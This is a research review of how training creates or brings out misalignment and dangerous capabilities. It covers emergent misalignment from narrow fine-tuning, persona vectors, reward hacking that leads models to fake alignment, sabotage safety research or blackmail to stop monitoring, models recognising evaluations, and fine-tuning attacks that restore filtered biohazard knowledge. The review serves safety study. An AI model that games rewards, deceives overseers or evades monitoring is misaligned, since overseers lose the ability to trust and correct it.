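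Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both start from a model that already has much internal structure. When a new disposition appears, that training may have either created it or made the model rely more on something that formed in pretraining.

### Misalignment from narrow fine-tuning

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, praising dictators and recommending crimes. This effect is called emergent misalignment. It largely disappeared when the requests said the insecure code was for a security course, so the flawed code alone does not explain it.

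Researchers measure the effect by having a second model rate each answer for alignment and coherence from 0 to 100. An answer typically counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excludes nonsense. The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. It was 20% on eight questions the team had selected, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Two models with the same rate can misbehave in entirely different ways, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026).

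In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues got the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused misalignment.

Insecure code produces the effect in fewer models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, compared models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code, to rule out damage that any fine-tuning might cause. Only 2 of 12 open models became significantly more misaligned with both seeds, and both had more than 200 billion weights. Smaller models can also become misaligned. All 12 models became misaligned after training on reckless medical advice, and Turner and colleagues (2025)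 produced misalignment rates of up to 40% in models with 14 billion weights.

### What changes first

Schreiber and Goldstein tested checkpoints throughout these short runs. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, a model with 671 billion weights, misalignment stayed close to the level of the secure-code control until step 8 of 40 and then rose sharply. By step 8, the model had made 93% of its progress at writing insecure code. Across the seven runs with emergent misalignment, the last safe checkpoint came at about step 21 on average, when the models had also made 93% of their progress on that task.

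They conclude that the misalignment comes from training for too long and that stopping early usually prevents it. The order of events supports stopping early better than it supports overtraining as the cause. Step 8 comes after about 1,000 examples, less than a fifth of one pass through the data, which isn't overtraining in the usual sense. A checkpoint also counted as safe if its difference from the control was not statistically significant, so a small effect could have begun earlier.

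The delay also depends on what the model is learning. With medical advice, misalignment appeared on average after the model had made 39% of its progress on the task, and no run reached 90% without becoming misaligned. This is partly because the test questions concern safety and harm, and reckless medical advice is itself harmful. When the researchers measured truthfulness instead, they found that most of the affected models learned the task first and became less truthful later, but in two runs truthfulness fell almost from the start.

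Arnold and Lörch (2025) divided the change in behaviour into parts. As Schreiber and Goldstein report, changes in style and persona peaked first, and alignment degraded last, at around 97% of training. The loss of alignment made up only about 3% of the total change in behaviour. A general measure of how much a model has changed could therefore miss the loss of alignment, which matters most for safety.

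Turner and colleagues looked for a matching event in the weights. They simplified fine-tuning until it trained only a rank-1 adapter, which changes one weight matrix by the product of two vectors. They reported a sharp transition between an aligned and a misaligned state. To find sudden turns, one can compare a vector $v_t$ at step $t$ with its values five steps earlier and later:

$$s(t) = \cos\left(v_{t-5}-v_t,\; v_{t+5}-v_t\right)$$

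If the vector moves from (0, 0) through (1, 0) to (2, 0), the two differences point in opposite directions and $s$ is −1. If it instead goes from (1, 0) to (1, 1), it turns 90 degrees and $s$ is 0. A spike in $s$ therefore marks a change of direction.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated this with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model with 14 billion weights, training it on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. The spike appeared at about step 200 of the first phase but not in the later phases. Yet 40 examples of good advice at the start of the second phase abruptly removed most of the misalignment. A sudden turn in the adapter is therefore not a reliable sign of a change in behaviour.

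The fast recovery was misleading because the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the team matched their lengths, most of the rapid realignment disappeared. OpenAI had reported a similar recovery in GPT-4o, where 35 steps on secure code, with four examples per step, almost eliminated misalignment. Length may not explain that result, since the experiment used different data, but it is an obvious thing to check.

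Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, used a continuous measure on the same Qwen model. It is the average log-probability of a set of misaligned answers minus that of matched aligned answers:

$$M = \overline{\ln p(\text{misaligned answer})} - \overline{\ln p(\text{aligned answer})}$$

This number can rise long before the model writes a misaligned answer. The first step of training on insecure code raised it more than a step on the same code labelled as educational. The size of this first increase also predicted on which questions the number would change most over the next 375 steps, with a correlation of about 0.8.

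This suggests that the change starts immediately and that using a threshold on judged answers makes it appear to start later. However, the first training step on ordinary, harmless chat raised the measure even more directly than the first step on insecure code did. The models trained on educational code also gave slightly more misaligned answers than those trained on insecure code, the reverse of the original result. The first step therefore provides some information about where training will lead, but it would be a poor warning sign of misalignment.

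### Persona features and where they come from

One explanation for emergent misalignment is that a model trained on bad answers comes to treat the assistant as the kind of character who would give them. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for such characters with an SAE trained on GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text. They ran the same questions through the model before and after fine-tuning and ranked the SAE's 2.1 million features by how much their activity rose. They then tested the top 1,000 by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the model's activations as it writes.

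The feature with the strongest effect, which the team calls the "toxic persona" feature, activates on toxic speech from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several other features with strong effects concern sarcasm and satire.

The team also trained separate models on different mixtures of good and bad answers. With 5% bad answers, the feature was considerably more active, but the misalignment score was still 0%. The score rose above zero only at 25% bad answers for health advice and 75% for code. This suggests that the feature can be more sensitive than the behavioural test. However, because the team compared finished models trained on different data, the result does not show that the feature becomes active before misaligned behaviour appears within a single run.

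The SAE's training text came from pretraining, so its features probably describe things the model had learned there. But the team applied the SAE to a GPT-4o model that had already gone through later training, so the experiment does not show when the feature formed. The reinforcement learning results offer different evidence, because a reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written answer. It seems unlikely that a reward could specify a whole malicious character, and more plausible that it selected one the model could already produce.

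Nadaf tested the role of existing structure by intervening during training. He ran the unmodified Qwen model on each of a set of neutral answers twice, once after a description of the speaker as reckless and once after a description of the speaker as cautious. The answer was identical both times, so any difference in its activations had to come from the description. The main directions of difference were similar for medicine, finance, sport and code.

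He then fine-tuned the model while removing these directions from its activations at every step. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, and removing random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

This is strong evidence that fine-tuning used structure already in the model, because Nadaf had measured the directions before any harmful training. It is weaker evidence that the structure is specific to misalignment, because removing it also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. The starting model had already been trained to follow instructions, so the structure could have formed during pretraining or afterwards.

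Nadaf also tested whether the loss landscape is degenerate along the persona directions, which might explain why a small amount of fine-tuning is enough. The loss grew with the square of the distance along these directions, as it does at an ordinary, non-degenerate minimum, and its curvature was about seven times that along random directions. Degeneracy therefore doesn't explain why this disposition is easy to bring out.

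Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning predicted how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. This was true of activations from both the pretrained model and the version trained to follow instructions. The finding shows that the outcome depends partly on the starting model, but the study did not identify which part of the model is responsible.

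### Persona vectors across training

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in *Persona Vectors* (2025), and Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, adapted it to pretraining checkpoints. For the trait "evil", they extracted the vector as follows:

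1. They wrote prompts that describe a character as harmful and others that describe the character as harmless. A pretrained model does not reliably follow instructions, so they used third-person stories about someone called Alex.
2. The model continued each prompt. A judge kept only coherent continuations that showed the intended trait.
3. At one layer, they averaged the activations over each group of continuations and subtracted:

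$$v = \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}$$

To test the vector, they added it to the model's activations on neutral questions and measured how much the trait increased.

In OLMo-3 7B, usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The effect of the "evil" vector levelled off by about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end. The traits could have formed even earlier, because the method only works on a model that can already write coherent text.

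Vectors from early checkpoints still steered the final assistant, even though the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. Later training changed how strongly the vectors worked. For "evil", supervised fine-tuning seemed to strengthen the effect, and direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, then weakened it. Another open model, Apertus-8B, showed broadly the same pattern.

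These results show that the assistant's direction for "evil" comes from early pretraining. The team did not fine-tune the models on bad data, so the results don't show whether emergent misalignment depends on that direction.

Chen, Arditi and colleagues had already linked persona vectors to fine-tuning. They measured how far a model's average activations moved along the vector:

$$\text{shift} = \frac{(\bar h_{\text{after}} - \bar h_{\text{before}})\cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

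If the vector is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the activations move by (1, 2), the shift along it is 11/5, or 2.2. Barez and colleagues report that these shifts correlated strongly with changes in the models' traits, both intended and unintended. Steering along the vector during fine-tuning limited how much of the trait the model acquired. If the added vector already makes the bad answers likely, training puts less pressure on the weights to change in that direction. Chen, Arditi and colleagues also used the vectors to flag harmful training examples in advance.

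*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested the contribution of pretraining directly, by changing what the pretraining text said about AI. Some of the four resulting models behaved much better at first, but all four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets. Text about AI is therefore not the main source of this vulnerability, at least in these models. The models could still have learned about malicious people from fiction, news and forums.

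*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used a small artificial world, where researchers can control all the text. It varied how much of the pretraining data showed misaligned behaviour, then fine-tuned on a narrow misaligned task. When the task was hard to learn, broad misalignment seemed to depend on whether the model had seen misaligned examples in pretraining. This supports the view that fine-tuning draws on structure formed in pretraining, although the artificial tasks are far simpler than human characters.

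### Misalignment from reward hacking

Reinforcement learning can produce a behaviour in stages even without a pretrained text model. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* follows agents in a gridworld, a simple environment of squares. Their regret, which is how much less reward they get than the best possible agent, fell in sharp steps while the local learning coefficient rose, as the theory predicts. These agents had to learn their strategies from the rewards. Stages like these are harder to interpret in a language model, because its pretraining text already describes cheating.

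Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task, for example by making a program's tests pass without solving the problem. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to do this in coding exercises also became misaligned elsewhere. The models pretended to be aligned, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals.

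In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the main effect in Llama 3.3 70B. They trained the model for 24 steps on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail. The prompt hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests could run. They measured misalignment by combining scores from simulated conversations with scores from two scenarios, in which the model could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system or could frame a colleague for breaking the law.

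The hacking rate and the misalignment score rose together. In runs that never learned to hack, the misalignment score did not rise. There was no sign of a long delay like the one Schreiber and Goldstein found with insecure code, but a short delay would be hard to see with only 24 steps and five runs.

The training method explains why the change is confined to a short period. For each problem, the model makes several attempts, and each attempt's weight in training depends on how its reward $r_i$ compares with the group's average:

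$$A_i = r_i - \bar r$$

If one of four attempts at a problem hacks the tests and gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, its advantage is 0.75 and the others each have −0.25. Training then makes the hack more likely. Once all four attempts hack the tests, every advantage is 0 and the problem no longer changes the model. In a second set of runs, where nearly every model was hacking after 10 to 15 steps, misalignment stayed flat once hacking reached about 100%.

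Learning to hack no longer led to broader misalignment when researchers told the model in the training prompt that passing the tests was the only goal and that hacking was acceptable. MacDiarmid and colleagues found this method, called inoculation prompting, the most reliable of the remedies they tried. In Jose and Stastny's runs, the inoculated models still learned to hack, but they ended up about as well aligned as models that had never learned to hack. A replication by the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit, so the result may depend on the model or the setting.

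Both groups of models learned to hack, so hacking alone can't be the cause. The misalignment seems to depend on what hacking implies about the character who does it. Jose and Stastny presume that pretraining creates this association, and they tried to undo it before the model learned to hack. They trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws in tests. The model then described reward hacking favourably, even when challenged. But after learning to hack, it was more misaligned than models not trained on the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36.

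In another experiment, they had more success in creating a new association, using documents which said that models that hack tend to judge actions by their consequences. Reinforcement learning then made the model's answers to ethical questions considerably more consequentialist, which it didn't do without the documents. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can bring out a disposition whose content came from earlier text. It also makes it more likely that ordinary misalignment from reward hacking arises this way, though it doesn't show that it does.

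The usual tests can miss this kind of misalignment. OpenAI trained models to hack real coding tasks. The models showed more deception and sabotage of oversight, but scored 0% on OpenAI's main test for emergent misalignment. The toxic persona feature was still more active in one of these models.

### Awareness of being tested

Tests of misalignment are less informative if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Researchers often measure this recognition by counting how often a model's written reasoning mentions that it may be under evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews several studies of how this changes during training. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that such mentions became much more common during reinforcement learning for general capabilities, without any training aimed at scheming.

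Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) tracked the same measure through OLMo-3's training stages. Such statements were negligible throughout pretraining, increased substantially with supervised fine-tuning, fell with direct preference optimisation and rose again with reinforcement learning. Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that extending only the reinforcement learning stage roughly doubled them.

These figures show when models start to write about being tested, but models may be able to recognise a test earlier. Fine-tuning teaches a model to reason in writing as an assistant, so part of the first rise may come from the new format. The fall and later return could mean that preference training only hid the ability, or that it removed the ability and reinforcement learning taught it again. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need to look in the activations at each stage for information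 about being tested, and check whether removing it changes the model's behaviour.

Counting how often models mention being tested can also miss how awareness of testing affects their behaviour. In another study that the review describes, fine-tuning models on documents about how evaluations are designed made them score as safer, although they never mentioned being tested. In the experiments by Apollo Research and OpenAI, reasoning about being evaluated made models less likely to act covertly. If a model's misalignment score falls during training, the model may therefore have become safer or better at recognising the test.

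## Forecasting or preventing a dangerous capability during training

Developers could try to detect a dangerous capability once it appears, predict it beforehand, or prevent it from forming. To detect it, they need a good test and checkpoints from before and after the change. To predict it, they have to say when it will appear before any test shows it, using a method that rarely predicts it in runs where it never appears. To prevent it, they need to know what to change, though not when the capability would appear, and then check that it doesn't come back and that the model keeps its other abilities.

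*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) shows that a probe can detect a failure without predicting it, although it studies models generating text rather than models in training. It tests probes meant to warn when a model is about to get stuck repeating itself. On a Mistral model, the probes detected 99% of these failures, but the median first alarm came after the repetition had started.

### False alarms over a long run

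Suppose a monitor examines 200 checkpoints and has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each one. If these chances are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm during the run is

$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87$$

On average, the monitor will raise two false alarms. If the dangerous change happens once and the monitor has a 90% chance of catching it, fewer than a third of all alarms will be real.

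The false-alarm rate per checkpoint would have to be about 1 in 3,900 to bring the probability of any false alarm in the run down to 5%. Measuring a rate that low would take many thousands of checkpoints from runs in which no dangerous capability appeared. Requiring two alarms in a row would reduce the probability to about 2% if the errors were independent. But neighbouring checkpoints are similar, so one false alarm makes another more likely, and the real benefit would be smaller.

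### Emergence laws

Benchmark scores can't be used to forecast a capability while every available model scores at chance. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, got more information from such models by fine-tuning them on the task. Fine-tuned models start to beat chance at a higher pretraining loss, and so earlier in their development, than models that only see a few examples in the prompt. With more fine-tuning data, they start to beat chance even earlier.

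The team describes accuracy as flat until the pretraining loss $L$ falls to a threshold $E$, and as a rising line after that:

$$\text{accuracy} = A\max(E - L,\,0) + B$$

Here $B$ is the starting accuracy and $A$ is the slope. An emergence law then describes how the threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples $D$:

$$E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

Researchers fit the constants to weak models, then set $D$ to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt to find the loss at which a model should manage the task without fine-tuning. Suppose the threshold is 2.2 with 1,000 fine-tuning examples and 2.1 with 100. If $\alpha$ is 1, each tenfold reduction in data lowers the threshold by 0.1, so a model with ten examples in its prompt should start to improve at a loss of 2.0.

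Snell and colleagues fitted the law to checkpoints of an OpenLLaMA model with 3 billion weights and predicted when models with 7 and 13 billion would improve. The predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true loss on all four benchmarks. They then left out later checkpoints to see how early the forecast would have worked. Reaching the capability took 4.3 times as much compute as the earliest successful forecast for exam questions (MMLU), 3.9 times for school mathematics (GSM8K), 2.3 times for grammar (CoLA) and 1.9 times for common sense (CommonsenseQA). In a single training run, the forecast would come after 23% to 53% of the compute needed to reach the capability. The mathematics figure is slightly generous, because a forecast that used more training than the earliest successful one missed the target.

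The larger models already existed, and the team compared different versions of the formula on the same four benchmarks. The team's one forecast about an untrained model concerns APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. Llama 2 with 70 billion weights solved 0.16% of them, and the law predicted that improvement would begin at about 325 billion weights, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Checking this would take a larger model trained on the same data. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) discusses emergence laws as earlier work, but no one appears to have published a test on a model trained after the forecast was made.

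To forecast a dangerous capability by fine-tuning, developers would also need examples of the dangerous task. Snell and colleagues warn that the method may work less well for agents that combine many skills. They also don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out an ability that is already there. If the ability is already there, anyone who can fine-tune the model could use that ability before ordinary tests detect it.

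### Forecasting memorised text

Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, tried to forecast whether a model would memorise a particular passage, such as one containing personal information. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly.

If a developer wrongly forecasts that the model will memorise a private passage, it throws away a cheap trial run. Failing to forecast memorisation is much worse, because the developer then pays for a full run and gets a model that can leak the passage. The team therefore cared most about recall (the share of passages memorised by the final model that had been flagged in the forecast) and less about precision (the share of flagged passages that the final model memorised).

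These are the results when checkpoints of the Pythia model with 12 billion weights predicted what the finished model would memorise:

| Share of training completed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| 30% | 0.915 | 0.575 |
| 45% | 0.913 | 0.641 |
| 58% | 0.911 | 0.711 |
| 72% | 0.916 | 0.809 |
| 86% | 0.943 | 0.916 |

If the finished model will memorise 1,000 passages, predictions from the earliest of these checkpoints identify 500 of them and wrongly flag about 45 others. Predictions from smaller models were no better. A fully trained model with 70 million weights identified 20% of what the largest model memorised, and one with 1.4 billion identified 55%. An earlier draft reported much higher recall for the checkpoints because of a coding error. The corrected result is largely negative, since reliable forecasts required a large part of the full training compute.

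The team suggested placing sensitive passages early in the data so that a partial training run would include them. But models are more likely to memorise passages that come late in training, so moving a passage earlier changes the outcome the developer wants to predict.

### Forecasts made before the event

Emergence laws and memorisation forecasts rely on the model's behaviour. Internal precursors, such as attention patterns that form before the ability they support, might give earlier warning. But Barez and colleagues conclude in their survey that nearly all the evidence for this is retrospective, because researchers chose what to measure after the mechanism had formed. They also report that nobody has yet demonstrated that the local learning coefficient can predict a transition in advance.

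With hindsight, researchers can choose from many measures the one that happened to change before the capability appeared. They also tend to study only runs in which it did appear, so they can't tell how often the measure would give a false alarm. In a real test, they would set the measure, the threshold and the predicted date in advance, and include runs in which the capability never forms.

Two preprints from 2026 claim to have done much of this. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) predicts when induction will emerge from the earlier growth of a previous-token head. Its constants were fixed before anyone measured the six test models. All six predictions were within 25% of the actual time, with a median error of 5%. A simpler version had a median error of 12.8%, using only a single attention score from step 512, which was 0.36% of the way through training and before any of the models could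 perform induction.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports forecasts for individual runs of small models and a blind test of them with preregistered rules. It also includes 18 runs in which changes to the data or architecture blocked the capability, and none produced a false alarm. These runs are the right kind of control, but 18 are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A method that gave a false alarm in 15% of such runs would still have about a 5% chance of giving none in 18.

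These results are a partial exception to the survey's conclusion, and both depend on circuit precursors. Earlier research had already identified the previous-token head, but for a new dangerous capability, developers would not know which head to watch and might have to let the capability form once to find out.

An earlier run may also be a poor guide to the next one. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that abilities such as copying a string emerge at different points in Pythia runs with different seeds. Inserting the learned attention patterns into an earlier checkpoint brings out the ability before it would normally appear. A precursor measured within a run could still help forecast when that run will gain the ability.

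Reward hacking is closer to the behaviours that worry safety researchers. Barez and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Abahana and colleagues that predicts it from signs such as uncertainty in the reward model and falling output diversity. The method scored 0.82, meaning that it ranks a case that leads to reward hacking as riskier than one that doesn't 82% of the time. To use this ranking as an alarm, developers would still have to choose a threshold and accept the resulting false alarms.

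### Removing hazardous text before training

Developers can try to prevent a capability without knowing when it would have appeared. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text related to biological hazards from the training data and compared three versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights. Each version trained on 550 billion tokens:

- The baseline used unfiltered text.
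- The strong filter removed every document with at least two terms from a blocklist, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main phase and 9.4% in the final phase of 50 billion tokens.
- The weak filter treated the main phase the same way, but in the final phase a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and kept about half of them.

The two-step filter used less than 1% of the compute needed for training.

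The team measured hazard-related knowledge with WMDP-Bio, which consists of multiple-choice questions about biology related to weapons but not itself dangerous. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, compared with 25% for guessing at random. The team therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version that scores each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models performed at chance. Their general abilities did not measurably decline.

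To test whether an attacker could restore the knowledge, the team fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the filtered subjects. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models to which existing protections were applied after pretraining. One such protection, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its activations on harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not increase the filtered models' hazardous knowledge.

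This is good evidence that adding missing knowledge is harder than uncovering hidden knowledge. The barrier is still modest, because the attack used about 0.06% as much text as the original training and took 17 hours on two GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good training text would be harder to obtain than computing power, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, but they have not measured how much text an attacker would need.

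Filtering also can't stop a model from using information in its prompt. When the team supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage. The team also tried training on deliberately false biology documents, which often raised the filtered models' scores instead of lowering them.

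Filtering pretraining text may be unsuitable for preventing harmful dispositions. Other researchers found that filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for behaviour that requires no specialised knowledge. This fits the evidence that emergent misalignment draws on common ideas about bad characters, which would be hard to remove from the training data.

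The experiment tested finished models, so it does not show which internal structures failed to form. The team released its models partly so that others could investigate this. The models were also fairly weak, and the team stopped training once the baseline passed 50% on the standard version of WMDP-Bio.

### Filtering tokens and confining what they teach

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens because a document can be harmless apart from one sentence. They used medical knowledge as a stand-in for a dangerous capability. They used medical features from a sparse autoencoder to label some text, then trained a classifier that needed less compute to label the rest. In one version, the medical tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model was not trained to predict them. A stricter version replaced them with a placeholder.

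In models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, token filtering removed medical ability with less damage to biology ability than document filtering did. Both methods worked better in larger models. With the stricter version of token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

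However, an attacker could restore the largest model's medical ability by fine-tuning, without needing 7,000 times as much effort. This took 13 times as many tokens after token filtering as after RMU, a method for suppressing knowledge in a trained model. Token filtering also did not make the model harder to control. When both models were trained to refuse medical questions, the strictly filtered model refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions.

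Filtering depends on finding the relevant text. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes an alternative for data with incomplete labels. The researchers train the model on all the text but block some changes to its weights, so that labelled text mainly changes a chosen part of the network. They delete that part after training.

The method can also capture related text that nobody labelled. In a model with 303 million weights, the team confined learning about the token "California" to one dimension of the residual stream in several layers. Tokens such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" became associated with the same dimension. In a small model trained on children's stories, the method was better than filtering at removing the ability to predict stories about forests when only some of those stories had labels. The largest model in these removal experiments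 had 0.7 billion weights, so it is unclear whether a complex dangerous capability could be confined this way.

Removing data can also affect what a model learns from the rest. Borkar and colleagues (2025), cited by Barez and colleagues, found that deleting some people's personal information made a model memorise more of other people's. Developers therefore need to retest the whole model after filtering, not only the capability they tried to remove.

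### Using checkpoints in practice

Barez and colleagues propose a procedure that combines monitoring with prevention:

1. Measure a chosen quantity at each checkpoint.
2. Decide in advance what range is acceptable and what to do if the model leaves it.
3. If it does, change the data or training method, or return to an earlier checkpoint and continue from there.
4. Test whether the capability has gone, and whether it returns with further training.

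They know of no published system that does all of this at scale. Persona vectors cover many of the steps for fine-tuning.

Outsiders can repeat the *Deep Ignorance* attacks because the models are public, but they can verify much less about commercial models. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful text, but none gave precise details of what they had removed or how they had tested the result. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models are much harder to fine-tune than comparable models, but Barez and colleagues note that OpenAI has not fully disclosed how it trained them.

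With only the final weights, outside evaluators can test how well a model resists an attack, but they can't tell when a capability appeared or whether an alarm went off during training. To verify a developer's claim about an intermediate checkpoint, they would need that checkpoint, the test, and proof that the developer chose the threshold before seeing the result.
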